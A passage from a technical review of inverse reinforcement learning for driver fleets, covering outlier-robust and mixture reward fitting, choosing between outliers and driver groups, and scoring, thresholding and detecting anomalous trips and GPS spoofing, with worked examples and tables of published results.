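The flags are almost perfect up to 40% outliers and useless from 50% onwards, but d has already fallen by half at 40%, so the reward error should be plotted separately. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar difference between measures when it swapped 0% to 50% of the labels used to train language reward models. The average reward margin between preferred and rejected answers fell by half at 16% swapped labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one, but accuracy did not follow the same curve. At 50%, the labels carried no information, yet one model's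 scores still tended to rise with answer length, which shows that a failed fit can still produce rewards that look orderly.

The curves depend on the kind of outlier. Drivers whose trips are ten times as long would reverse d at a share between 9% and 10%. Outliers that barely differ from typical trips can be hard to detect. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) made the smallest changes that would alter the best decision, and its scores could not reliably detect them. No method clearly improved on ordinary unweighted training in that test, perhaps because such small changes did little damage. Missed outliers are therefore less worrying when the reward error stays low.

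Recorded data may already contain a share c of outliers, in which case seeding a share s brings the total to s + c(1 − s). If 10% of the recorded drivers already follow the rival reward, seeding only 44% brings the total to 50%. An analyst who expects 10% contamination would want the fit to remain stable well above 10%, from every reasonable starting point and for every kind of outlier plausible in the fleet.

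## Deciding whether atypical drivers form a second group

If 40 of the 100 fictitious drivers prefer the side road, the slack programme still finds the preference of the other 60 and flags all 40 as outliers. But "outlier" is a poor label for so many drivers, especially when they agree with one another.

A model with one shared reward plus outliers suits a fleet in which most drivers have similar preferences and the rest have little in common with each other. It is wrong for a fleet with several groups that each have their own consistent reward, or one in which preferences vary so smoothly that any line between typical and atypical drivers is arbitrary.

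Koev's thesis shows that one reward can describe a mixed group of drivers poorly. Koev trained a single reward on equal parts of egoistic, prosocial and altruistic driving at a simulated intersection. The three kinds of driver reached their destination in 70%, 54% and 0% of episodes, an average of 41%. The policy learned from the mixture fell below that average, arriving in 24% of episodes and running out of time in 58%. Koev did not run the planned tests with a malicious minority, so these results concern balanced groups, not outliers.

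### One reward for each driver

The opposite extreme is a separate reward for every driver. Huang and colleagues compared personal rewards with a general one, using 100 vehicles recorded on US Highway 101, half of which changed lanes. The personal rewards did better in their comparison. They cut each vehicle's track into 50 five-second clips, fitted a personal reward to 35 of them and tested it on the other 15. They fitted the general reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. They measured error as the distance from the driver's true final position to the nearest endpoint among the three most probable predicted trajectories.

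| Model | Mean error on test clips |
|---|---|
| Personal reward | 2.07 m |
| General reward | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-changing rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The general reward achieves three quarters of the improvement over the standard rules. The further gain from personal rewards is statistically significant, but the test probably exaggerates it. Each track lasted only 50 to 70 seconds, so its 50 five-second clips must overlap heavily, and a random split puts nearly the same moments in the training and test sets. This overlap helps personal rewards most, because all their training clips come from the vehicle being tested. The gap also shrank from 0.62 m to 0.41 m when the planner had to forecast the surrounding traffic instead of using its recorded movements.

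A reward estimated from only a few of a driver's trips is unreliable. In the two-road example, 28% of typical drivers take the main road on all 10 trips, so their maximum-likelihood estimate of w is infinite. The standard error for a typical driver is about 1, half the size of w. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend sharing information across travellers while still allowing individual differences. One way is to let only a small part of the reward vary. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses maximum-entropy IRL to fit a single angle per vehicle that sets how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests.

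### A distribution of driving costs

A distribution of rewards is a middle option between one reward and 100. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) learns such a distribution in two ways. The first method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the trajectories' features and learns one cost function per cluster. The second learns a cost function for every trajectory. To predict a new driver's behavior, it finds the k most similar trajectories and combines their cost functions, giving more weight to closer ones.

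The first experiment used 2,000 simulated trajectories from two clearly separate kinds of driver, with 200 withheld for testing. The second used 270 real trajectories from roundabouts in Germany and the United States, with 210 for training and 60 for testing. The real drivers' cost functions depended on acceleration, jerk and deviation from a desired speed. The figures below are average distances between predicted and true positions.

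| Method | Simulated drivers | Roundabout drivers |
|---|---|---|
| One cost function | 0.056 m | 9.91 m |
| One per cluster | 0.010 m | 8.67 m |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.003 m | 6.46 m |

Clustering removed more than 80% of the error in the simulated data, which contained two real groups. On the roundabouts, three clusters removed only 13%, while nearest neighbours removed 35%. This suggests that the real drivers differed more by degree than by type. The comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours, because Sun and colleagues report the result for k = 19, the best value they tried. They also found that very small k worked poorly on the noisy, sparse real data, and that averaging over more of the similar trajectories reduced the errors.

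Ten students watched 60 videos of driving generated from the learned costs and said whether each driver seemed to be tracking a desired speed, minimising acceleration or doing neither. Their answers largely matched the clusters. That makes the clusters useful descriptions, but it doesn't show that drivers form separate groups, because people can recognise "cautious" and "brisk" driving even when most drivers fall somewhere between.

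### Fitting several rewards at once

Mixture IRL, also called multiple-intention IRL, assumes K groups with rewards θ₁ to θ_K. Group k makes up a share ρₖ of the data, and nobody knows in advance which trajectory belongs to which group. The probability of trajectory τᵢ is then

P(τᵢ) = Σₖ ρₖ P(τᵢ | θₖ)

where P(τᵢ | θₖ) can come from the Boltzmann or the maximum-entropy model. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the usual EM fit for the maximum-entropy model, which repeats three updates:

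1. Compute the probability that trajectory i belongs to group k: uᵢₖ = ρₖ P(τᵢ | θₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ P(τᵢ | θⱼ).
2. Set each share ρₖ to the average of uᵢₖ over all trajectories.
3. Move each θₖ along the gradient Σᵢ uᵢₖ (f(τᵢ) − Eₖ[f]), where f(τᵢ) holds the trajectory's feature totals and Eₖ[f] the totals that the model expects for group k.

The third update is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with weighted trips. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' reliability weights, each trip's weights must add up to 1 across the groups. A trip that fits no group therefore still counts fully, mostly towards whichever group fits it least badly, so a plain mixture has no protection against outliers. One remedy is to add a component with a fixed reward of zero, under which drivers choose at random. Assigning a trip to this component has the same effect as giving it a reliability weight of zero.

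For the fleet with 60 drivers at w = 2 and 40 at w = −2, i stands for a driver, and the probabilities of that driver's 10 trips are multiplied together. The fit starts with equal shares and weak guesses of w = 0.5 and w = −0.5. The probability of belonging to the first group is then 98% for a driver with nine main-road trips and 2% for a driver with one. After one full round, using the expected number of drivers at each count of main-road trips, the shares are 59% and 41%, and the values of w are 1.90 and −1.74. Further rounds lead to shares of 60% and 40%, with w = 2 and w = −2.

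Fitting the mixture gives a reward for each of the two groups and each group's share of drivers, but it doesn't label either group atypical. Nearly every driver clearly belongs to one group. Only a driver with exactly five main-road trips is hard to place, because the probability that they belong to the larger group is 60%, the same as that group's share.

If both groups start at the pooled estimate, w = 0.31, every driver has the same membership probabilities, so both rewards receive the same update and the groups never separate.

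### Why one choice per driver is not enough

If each driver makes one trip, the data reduce to one number, the fraction of main-road trips. In the 60/40 fleet that fraction is 57.6%. A single group with w = 0.31 predicts the same fraction, and so does a fleet in which 57.6% of drivers always take the main road and the rest never do. These three descriptions have the same likelihood however many drivers the analyst adds, so no algorithm can choose between them without further assumptions.

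A second trip by each driver shows that a single reward doesn't fit the whole fleet. Under w = 0.31, 49% of drivers would take different roads on their two trips, but in the 60/40 fleet only 21% do. Two trips per driver still don't determine the groups, because a fleet in which half the drivers take the main road on 95% of trips and the other half on 20% would produce the same numbers of repeated and mixed choices.

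Two groups become identifiable in principle with three trips per driver, and they are easy to tell apart with 10. A driver who takes the main road on six of 10 trips has a 98.8% probability of belonging to the larger group, compared with 2.7% for a driver who takes it on four.

Trips on different days are better evidence of a driver's lasting preference than a single long trip. A long trip contains many decisions, so it can carry more information than one choice between two roads, but those decisions share a destination, a time of day and perhaps a passenger. If a driver's only trip avoids the motorway at every junction, an errand could explain it as well as a lasting preference could.

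### How many groups to fit

EM requires the number of groups to be fixed in advance. A Dirichlet process can be used instead, as a prior that allows new groups to appear as the data require. If n drivers already have a group, the next driver joins an existing group of size nₖ with prior probability nₖ / (n + κ) and starts a new one with probability κ / (n + κ). A larger concentration κ makes new groups more likely. For 100 drivers, the expected number of groups under the prior is about five at κ = 1 and 1.5 at κ = 0.1.

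Suppose that 99 drivers are in the main-road group and a 100th driver takes the main road on one of 10 trips. At κ = 1, the prior probability that this driver belongs to a new group is only 1%. But the trips are about 2.1 million times as likely under a new group, if that group's main-road probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as under the main-road group. Combined with the prior, this gives odds of about 21,000 to 1 for a new group. In this model an outlier is a group of one, so outliers differ from a second group only in size.

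Choi and Kim published a nonparametric Bayesian IRL method of this kind in 2012. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods need far more computation and that few people have applied them to continuous states and actions, which detailed driving data usually have.

Their own method avoids the problem by clustering behaviour before learning any reward. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, with similar behaviour given similar numbers. A graph algorithm then finds the clusters without needing their number in advance, and ordinary IRL learns a reward for each one. The method outperformed Ess-InfoGAIL, which does need the number of groups, in both clustering and reward learning.

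However, similar behaviour does not guarantee a similar reward. Sun and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that also clustered first. In the earlier rush-hour example, comparing routes alone could put drivers with the same reward in different clusters. Fitting the rewards and the groups together can avoid this error if the features include travel time.

### LiMIIRL's warm start and the Porto taxis

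EM can settle on poor groups, so *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) uses clustering, but only to choose where EM begins. It runs a standard algorithm such as k-means on each trip's feature totals and takes the cluster sizes as the initial shares. It sets each cluster's initial reward using either the cluster's average features or a separate maximum-likelihood fit. EM can then reassign any trips that the clustering put in the wrong group.

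They prove that the version with average features starts close to a solution when the groups are well separated, in the sense that one more EM round would barely change the membership probabilities. This does not guarantee that the rewards are right. For implementation, it also matters that the printed reward update weights the trajectories' probabilities, while the standard update weights their logarithms, as in the gradient above.

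They tested this on a grid world with three known groups and 100 training trajectories, and repeated the test on 100 random grids. The table compares random starts, the warm start from maximum-likelihood fits, and a fit that was given every trajectory's true group.

| | Random start | Warm start | Known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM rounds | 17.2 | 3.4 | – |
| Negative log-likelihood on test data | 20.05 | 19.65 | 19.65 |
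| Clustering error (0 is perfect) | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Reward error | 6.75 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

The warm start cut the clustering error by 77% on these figures, although the text gives 90%. The likelihoods were not statistically distinguishable. A fit with the wrong groups can therefore predict almost as well as one with the right groups, so likelihood alone cannot confirm that a group exists.

The driving experiment used taxi GPS records from Porto in 2013 and 2014, on a network of 292,604 road segments. Snoswell and colleagues described each segment by 24 features, covering road type, number of lanes and part of the city. A Dirichlet-process version of Gaussian clustering suggested about three groups. They then ran this experiment eight times, each time training on 1,000 trips and testing on 8,000.

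| Starting point | EM rounds | Training time | Negative log-likelihood on test trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 | 198 minutes | 305.4 ± 3.2 |
| Warm start, average features | 4.2 | 243 minutes | 304.0 ± 3.2 |
| Warm start, maximum likelihood | 1.2 | 68 minutes | 305.6 ± 1.2 |

The maximum-likelihood version saved about 130 minutes but didn't predict any better. Snoswell and colleagues think starting from average features saved no time because the taxis' features overlap too much for the separation assumption to hold. Such overlap would also be a reason for caution about the three groups themselves. The comparison includes no single-reward model, so it can't show that three rewards describe Porto's taxis better than one.

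About 85% to 90% of drivers appeared to share a preference for higher speed limits, and the remaining rewards favoured the eastern suburbs or roads other than highways. This pattern could equally be one shared reward plus outliers. The model also assigns trips rather than drivers to groups, so a taxi may belong to different groups on different days, and a preference for the eastern suburbs may partly reflect where passengers wanted to go.

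### Groups with common limits

Drivers can want different things and still respect the same limits. Shah and colleagues add a shared set of forbidden states to the mixture, so any trajectory that enters a forbidden state has probability zero under every group. They tested this on a six-by-six grid with 10 trajectories from an agent that preferred grass and 10 from one that preferred rocks. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless cells that neither agent had visited.

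This structure is attractive for a fleet because "atypical" could then mean breaking a common limit rather than belonging to the smaller group. But under the current method, a state can be a possible limit only if no trajectory enters it, so one driver who cuts across a pedestrian square would rule the square out. Detecting dangerous driving this way would require either training data that contains none or a rule that tolerates a few violations.

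### A procedure for choosing between outliers and groups

An analyst can compare three kinds of model on the same fleet: one reward, one reward plus a random component, and several rewards. The table gives the expected log-likelihood of a new driver's 10 trips for three versions of the two-road fleet, where higher is better. Each model uses the parameter values that best fit a very large sample.

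| Model | 60 main-road, 40 side-road drivers | 90 main-road, 10 side-road drivers | 60 main-road drivers, 40 coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | −6.82 | −4.94 | −5.85 |
| One reward plus random component | −5.53 | −4.26 | −5.45 |
| Two rewards | −4.32 | −3.98 | −5.45 |

In the first fleet, the random component improves on a single reward because it absorbs the side-road drivers, but a second reward describes them much better. In the last fleet, the second reward comes out as zero. The middle fleet shows that even 10 drivers justify a second reward if they agree with one another. The likelihood scores measure this agreement but don't determine how large a group has to be, so the procedure can't rely on them alone.

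1. **Split the data by driver.** Hold out whole drivers, so that no driver's trips appear in both the training and the test set. Rotate the split until every driver has been in the test set once. With 10% atypical drivers, a single test set of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none of them, and nearly all the gain from a second reward comes from those drivers.
2. **Fit the candidates.** Start with one reward, then add a random component, then try two, three and four rewards, each with and without the random component. Use the same features and penalties throughout.
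3. **Compare held-out likelihood.** For each pair of models, compute the difference for every driver, then the average difference and its standard error. Prefer the simpler model unless the gain is clearly larger than the error. If the likelihood keeps creeping up as groups are added, preferences probably vary continuously, and a distribution of rewards is the better description.
4. **Refit.** Use several random starts, a warm start and random resamples of the drivers. The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, so match them by their rewards before comparing. A credible group keeps roughly the same share, reward and members. If the likelihood is stable but the members change, the model may still predict well, but nobody should label individual drivers with it.
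5. **Check the size of each group.** In the two-road example, a group of 10 drivers with 10 trips each determines its w with a standard error of about 0.3, and a group of three with about 0.6. With dozens of features a small group's reward is much less certain, and it is safer to leave such drivers as outliers until more data arrive.
6. **Look for a missing feature.** Check the groups for the same patterns as slack, such as clustering by hour or district. If a missing feature explains the second group, add it and start again, because one reward may then be enough.

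Choosing which group counts as typical is a separate decision. Koev objects that multiple-intention methods return a collection of rewards without identifying which one an automated car should follow, and a fleet operator has the same problem. If 10 taxi drivers inflate fares in the same way, a mixture model can assign them their own reward and a 10% share, but it won't flag any of them as atypical. The largest group may be the drivers who speed, so the operator can't decide by group size and needs outside evidence, such as complaints, road rules or a few drivers known to be reliable.

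Once the operator has accepted some groups as legitimate, an outlier is a driver whose behavior does not fit the reward of any accepted group. If the operator accepts both groups in the 60/40 fleet, drivers who consistently take the side road are no longer outliers. A driver who alternates between the roads becomes one, although that driver would have looked ordinary under the pooled reward, w = 0.31.

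## Scoring new drivers and setting the alarm threshold

Slack variables and reliability weights apply only to trajectories in the training data. To judge a driver who joins the fleet later, an operator keeps the learned reward fixed and computes a score for the new trips. The operator also needs to set the score that triggers an alarm, based on how rare anomalous drivers are and how serious false alarms and missed detections would be.

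### Likelihood and lost value

The most direct score is the log-likelihood of the driver's choices under the Boltzmann model. If the operator has accepted several groups, the mixture likelihood can replace it, so that a driver who fits any one group scores well.

A second score is the value lost against the best available action:

L(s, a) = max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over all actions b in state s. With β = 1, the two scores are related by

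log P(a | s) = −L(s, a) − log Σ exp(−L(s, b))

The last term grows with the number of good alternatives. In the two-road fleet, a side-road trip loses 2 units of value and has a log-likelihood of −2.13, while a main-road trip loses nothing and has a log-likelihood of −0.13. At a junction with four equally good roads, no choice loses any value, but each has a log-likelihood of −1.39. Ten such junctions give a total of −13.9, not far from the −19.3 of the driver who took the main road once in 10 trips. Unlike scoring by lost value, scoring by likelihood therefore penalises drivers for passing through junctions with many good roads.

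Both scores depend only on differences between actions, so potential shaping doesn't change them, but it can change a trip's raw reward. If shaping adds a bonus of 5 for entering a district, a trip that ends there keeps the bonus and scores 5 points higher.

In *OIL-AD*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) built a detector based on comparing the driver's actions with the best ones. They trained a neural network to imitate normal trips and used its outputs, before conversion to probabilities, as Q-values. This method needs neither known transition probabilities nor a simulator, a requirement they regard as the main practical obstacle for earlier IRL detectors. Their first feature measures whether the driver picks the best action in each state. The second measures whether the state's value rises along the trip, as it should when the destination gets closer.

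They prove that the value rises throughout every optimal trip if each step before arrival has the same negative reward. If the rewards vary, the value may fall. For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and the next state has a value of −20. If the current step has a reward of −0.1, the current state has a value of −0.1 + 0.99 × (−20) = −19.9, so the value falls from −19.9 to −20 on a normal trip. A free-flowing road before an expensive toll bridge could have this effect.

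*Detecting Anomalous Agent Decision Sequences Based on Offline Imitation Learning* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper on the same method, describes a detector that computes both features over a sliding window and raises an alarm when they leave a boundary drawn around normal data. On two real datasets and a simulated one, its F1 score was on average about 14% higher than existing methods' scores. F1 combines recall, the share of anomalies a detector finds, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

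### Correcting for length and difficulty

A driver's total log-likelihood falls with every decision. In the two-road fleet, a typical driver's expected total is −3.7 after 10 decisions and −36.5 after 100, so a cutoff set for short records would flag every long one.

Dividing by the number of decisions removes this trend, but averages over short records vary more. A rule that flags anyone who takes the main road on at most 60% of trips would flag 2.3% of typical drivers with 10 trips and almost none with 100.

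Measuring the distance from the normal range deals with both problems. For each state, the Boltzmann model gives the expected log-likelihood of a typical choice, which is minus the entropy H(s), and its variance v(s). The standardised score is

z = Σ [log P(aₜ | sₜ) + H(sₜ)] / √(Σ v(sₜ))

with both sums over all decisions. It also corrects for difficulty, because a junction with four equal roads now contributes zero. In the two-road fleet H is 0.365 and v is 0.42, so the driver with one main-road trip in 10 has z = −7.6.

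Reading these z-scores against a normal distribution can give badly wrong results for short records. For example, a driver with six main-road trips has z = −2.7. The normal distribution puts 0.3% of typical drivers at or below that score, but the true figure is 2.3%. Basing the cutoff on the actual scores of typical drivers avoids this error.

Difficulty also depends on where the trip starts and ends. *CausalTAD* (2024), a method for ride-hailing trips, addresses a bias in models that score a route given its origin and destination. An outside factor may influence both which trips people take and which routes they choose. A model that learns the resulting association from past trips can then score routes incorrectly when the mix of origins and destinations changes. CausalTAD estimates the probability of a route as if that factor had no influence on the origin and destination. It updates the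 score in constant time at each new road segment, so it can run during a trip.

### Uncertainty in the reward

A low score is weaker evidence if the reward is uncertain in that part of the network. Oh and Iyengar addressed this in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented in 2019 and posted as a preprint in 2020. They describe it as the first use of IRL for anomaly detection.

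Their reward is a neural network with a shared body and 10 output heads, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The mean over the heads estimates the reward of a step, and their standard deviation measures uncertainty. This approximates a Bayesian posterior at much lower cost than training 10 separate networks. The normality score of a step is

n(s, a) = (mean reward over the heads − average reward in the data) / standard deviation of reward in the data

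and the score of a trip is the average over its steps. A basic version flags anything with a score of −2 or less. A second version also requires the standard deviation over the heads to be at most 1.5, so it withholds a flag when the heads disagree.

Oh and Iyengar tested both versions on two collections of GPS records. They chose 10 of the 182 people in GeoLife, each with many trajectories, and learned a separate reward for each person. The anomalies were mostly other people's trajectories inserted into each person's record, plus some unusual trips labelled by hand. The second collection contained over a million trips by 442 taxi drivers in Porto, for whom they learned one shared reward. They defined taxi trips longer than 50 minutes as anomalies and cut off the ends so that length alone would not identify them.

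| Data | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLife, 5% anomalies | Reward score | 0.81 | 0.158 | 0.264 |
| | Reward score with uncertainty rule | 0.81 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| | LSTM autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.192 |
| GeoLife, 10% anomalies | Reward score | 0.85 | 0.314 | 0.458 |
| | Reward score with uncertainty rule | 0.84 | 0.353 | 0.495 |
| | LSTM autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.199 | 0.312 |
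| Porto taxis | Reward score | 0.566 | 0.924 | 0.702 |
| | Reward score with uncertainty rule | 0.534 | 0.936 | 0.680 |
| | LSTM autoencoder | 0.555 | 0.871 | 0.678 |

The strongest of the other methods was the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs a trajectory. A poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. The reward score clearly outperformed the autoencoder on GeoLife but only slightly in Porto. The uncertainty rule raised precision in every test, but in Porto it lowered recall enough to reduce F1.

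These tests differ considerably from the task of finding bad drivers. A long cross-town taxi ride is usually legitimate, and someone else's trajectory differs from a person's own routine far more than a route padded to raise the fare differs from an honest one. Each GeoLife user's recall is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests only 10 anomalies per user. The score also uses the raw reward without comparing it to the rewards of available alternatives, so a driver may get a low score for taking an unpopular road even when it is the only sensible route to their destination.

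Disagreement between the heads reflects limited data but not contamination. In the two-road fleet with 10% atypical drivers, all the heads would estimate nearly the same reward, and it would be too low.

Whether disagreement should prevent a flag is also debatable. In *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving*, Oh, Lee and colleagues staged 369 abnormal driving situations on a Korean test track and compared several scores that do not use a reward. Disagreement among the components of a prediction model was the best sign of a car failing to keep its lane, while reconstruction error was best for near-collisions. The model's estimate of ordinary noise in the data was useless, and with five consecutive frames as input it did worse than chance. A driver doing something new may therefore produce the same disagreement that prevents a flag in Oh and Iyengar's second version. Oh and Iyengar suggest passing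 uncertain cases to a person, which seems safer than dropping them.

### Detection partway through a trip

A detector must raise an alarm before the trip ends to help prevent a crash or an inflated fare, but checking repeatedly during the trip gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

The two-road fleet shows the size of this effect if we treat the trips as successive decisions. Suppose the rule flags a driver whose side-road choices outnumber main-road choices by at least two. Applying it once, after 10 decisions, flags 0.04% of typical drivers, while applying it after every decision flags 1.8%, most of whom chose the side road in their first two decisions.

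Raising the cutoff solves the problem here with little loss of detection performance. Each side-road choice multiplies the likelihood ratio of atypical to typical driver by e², and each main-road choice divides it by e², so a lead of m side-road choices over main-road choices gives a ratio of exp(2m). For any correctly specified likelihood ratio, the chance that a typical driver's ratio reaches a level K is at most 1/K, however long the operator keeps checking. Requiring a lead of four therefore limits the chance of a false alarm for a typical driver to 0.03%. It still detects 98% of atypical drivers within 10 decisions, and detection takes about five decisions on average.

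A score averaged over a whole trip reacts slowly when an anomaly starts late. In one GeoLife example, Oh and Iyengar's step-by-step score fell during a detour and returned to normal on the way back, so averaging over a short window would have located the detour better than averaging over the trip. The window must be long enough to contain several informative decisions.

Wang, Alpcan and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, score a trip at two scales as it unfolds. They divide it into stretches between common turning points. A learned Q-value scores each choice of the next turning point. If the choice passes, a diffusion model adds noise to the stretch and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error raises the alarm. The F1 scores below, in percent, come from taxi trips in Chengdu with artificial anomalies.

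| Score | Large detour | Small detour | Switch between routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value only | 96.6 | 0 | 97.7 |
| Reconstruction error only | 84.2 | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| Both | 95.8 | 93.7 | 91.4 |

The Q-value cannot detect a small detour that begins and ends on the same stretch, because the driver still reaches the expected turning point. Using both scores covers all three cases but does slightly worse on each than the better single score, as expected when either score can flag a normal trip. Wang and colleagues tuned every method for its best F1, so an operator who has to set the cutoffs in advance would probably get lower scores. They also apply the same cutoff to the raw Q-value in every state. Subtracting the best available Q-value first would make the cutoff mean the same thing in each state.

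### Detecting false GPS positions

Reward-based scores can also reveal errors in the recorded data when the driver is behaving normally. In *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2023) tried to detect attacks that feed a vehicle false satellite signals. They used maximum-entropy IRL to learn driving costs such as acceleration, changes of heading and distance to the car ahead. They then computed the lowest-cost trajectory from the vehicle's current state and compared the observed trajectory with it.

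Three numbers summarise the comparison. The first is the ratio of the observed cost to the lowest possible cost, which is related to lost value. The second is how far the current cost departs from the average so far, and the third is the average distance in metres between the two trajectories. The detector keeps the highest value each number has reached so far, and a decision tree uses these maxima to classify the trajectory.

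In the first test, a simulated attack gradually shifted a self-driving car's estimated position far enough that the car would leave the road. In the second, false position messages from a car at a roundabout in Ann Arbor triggered collision warnings in another car.

| | Self-driving car | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between checks | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| False alarms | 2 of 23 | 2 of 252 |
| Missed attacks | 1 of 27 | 0 of 243 |
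| Mean time to detection | 12.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Mean time until the attack succeeds | 28.7 s | 2.8 s |

At the roundabout, checking each complete trajectory once gave one false alarm and missed five attacks. Repeated checking therefore found five more attacks, with one more false alarm. The paper prints the roundabout's false-alarm rates as 0.004% and 0.008%, but the counts give 0.4% and 0.8%. In an earlier poster, Yang and colleagues reported a third test, on city-street data, with two false alarms in 49 normal trajectories and one miss in 35 attacks. Detection took 2.6 seconds, while the attack took 4.7 seconds to succeed.

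The self-driving test is small, so two false alarms in 23 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 28%. An inaccurate road direction in the map caused one of them. At the roundabout, one false alarm was a genuine driver who averaged only 3.5 m/s, which is very rare there. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that the method could also find unusual driving.

These results depended on the distance between the trajectories as well as the learned costs. Without that distance, normal and attacked cases overlapped in the plots. The decision tree also needs examples of attacks for training, so Yang and colleagues limit the method to known attacks. Weaker attacks were harder to detect. When the sideways shift was reduced to a fifth, or 18 cm, the detector missed 10 of 27 attacks, although a shift that small would leave the car in its lane.

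### TRAP and its benchmark

Bastola and colleagues built their detector, TRAP, to replace the hand-tuned reward threshold with a trained classifier. It works in five steps:

1. Add different amounts of noise to a simulated expert driver and rank the resulting trajectories, with less noise counting as better.
2. Fit a reward under which better-ranked trajectories have higher totals, using the same kind of comparison model as research on preference labels.
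3. Label each training trajectory by whether it ends in a crash or off the road.
4. Cut the trajectories at random points but keep the labels, so that the classifier has to learn early signs of a crash.
5. Train DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the observations, actions and estimated rewards.

The method learns its reward from a ranking that the researchers created with noise. It does not estimate a majority preference or mark outliers in its training data, so it is not a joint fit. It also uses crash labels, which Li and colleagues' approach does not need.

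Bastola and colleagues trained TRAP on 5,000 trajectories and evaluated it on more than 14,000, all simulated. Test trajectories counted as anomalous if they met fixed rules for zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, frequent lane changes or tailgating. TRAP reached an F1 of 0.822, an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of 0.902. The table compares it with three other methods. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision, recall, F1 and accuracy.

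| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normal trajectories flagged | Correct flags at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.754 | 0.902 | 0.822 | 23% | 4% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.949 | 0.54 | 0.688 | 2% | 19% |
| LSTM classifier with crash labels | 0.925 | 0.508 | 0.656 | 3% | 14% |
| Oh and Iyengar's method, reimplemented | 0.318 | 0.579 | 0.411 | 97% | 0.6% |

Isolation Forest is a general outlier detector with no model of driving. It splits the data at random and flags observations that become isolated after few splits. It beat TRAP in some settings, with an F1 of 0.889 against 0.869 when the training data lacked the two most common kinds of anomaly, and 0.834 against 0.814 under moderate sensor noise from fog, sunlight and dust. But it was less dependable, and at the highest noise level its F1 fell to 0.617, while TRAP's was 0.803.

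The poor result for Oh and Iyengar's method comes from a reimplementation by Bastola and colleagues, so it is weak evidence about the original. The reimplementation flagged 97% of normal trajectories but only 58% of anomalous ones, so reversing every flag would have raised its accuracy from 27% to 73%. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the anomaly score ranks trajectories backwards. The cause could be the implementation or a reward poorly suited to simulated laser-scanner data.

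### Why rare anomalies make most flags wrong

Prevalence is the fraction of anomalous drivers or trips among those being scored. If a detector has recall R and flags a fraction F of normal trips, then at prevalence π

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

TRAP's published results are enough to calculate the share of test trajectories that are anomalous and the false-alarm rate. A recall of 0.902 and a precision of 0.754 imply an average of 0.098 misses and 0.294 false alarms per anomalous trajectory, or 0.392 errors in total. With an accuracy of 0.828, errors make up 0.172 of all trajectories, so about 44% of trajectories are anomalous (0.172 / 0.392). TRAP therefore wrongly flags about 23% of normal trajectories.

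Few fleets have so many anomalies. The share is high partly because the test labels count any turn with a lateral acceleration above 0.8 m/s² as anomalous, a limit taken from a study of passenger comfort. If only 1% of trips were anomalous, 10,000 trips would contain 100 anomalies. At the same error rates, TRAP would find 90 of them and also flag about 2,275 normal trips, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could flag no more than 0.9% of normal trips.

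Prevalence can also change the ranking of methods. At 1% prevalence, Isolation Forest's F1 would be about 0.29 and TRAP's about 0.07, although TRAP has the higher F1 in the benchmark.

Oh and Iyengar's results show the same effect. When the share of anomalies in the GeoLife test fell from 10% to 5%, the precision of the version with the uncertainty rule fell from 0.353 to 0.178. The detector changed little, since the figures imply that it flagged 17% of normal trajectories in the first test and 20% in the second.

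Even with the low error rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout, most alarms would be false if attacks were very rare. With two false alarms per 252 normal trajectories and no misses, 56% of alarms would be correct if 1% of trajectories were under attack, but only about 1% would be correct if one in 10,000 were.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, C_M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a driver with a given score is anomalous. Flagging this driver costs C_F (1 − p) on average and not flagging costs C_M p, so the operator should flag when

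p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the likelihoods of the driver's record under typical and anomalous behaviour are known, the same rule becomes

likelihood ratio > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

where the ratio has the anomalous likelihood on top. Rarer anomalies therefore call for a stricter threshold.

The next table applies this to 10,000 new drivers in the two-road example, each with 10 trips. Atypical drivers make up 1% of them, so the false alarms come from the other 9,900.

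| Flag drivers with at most this many main-road trips | Missed, of 100 | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 36 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.003 | 232 | 30% |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 1,059 | 9% |

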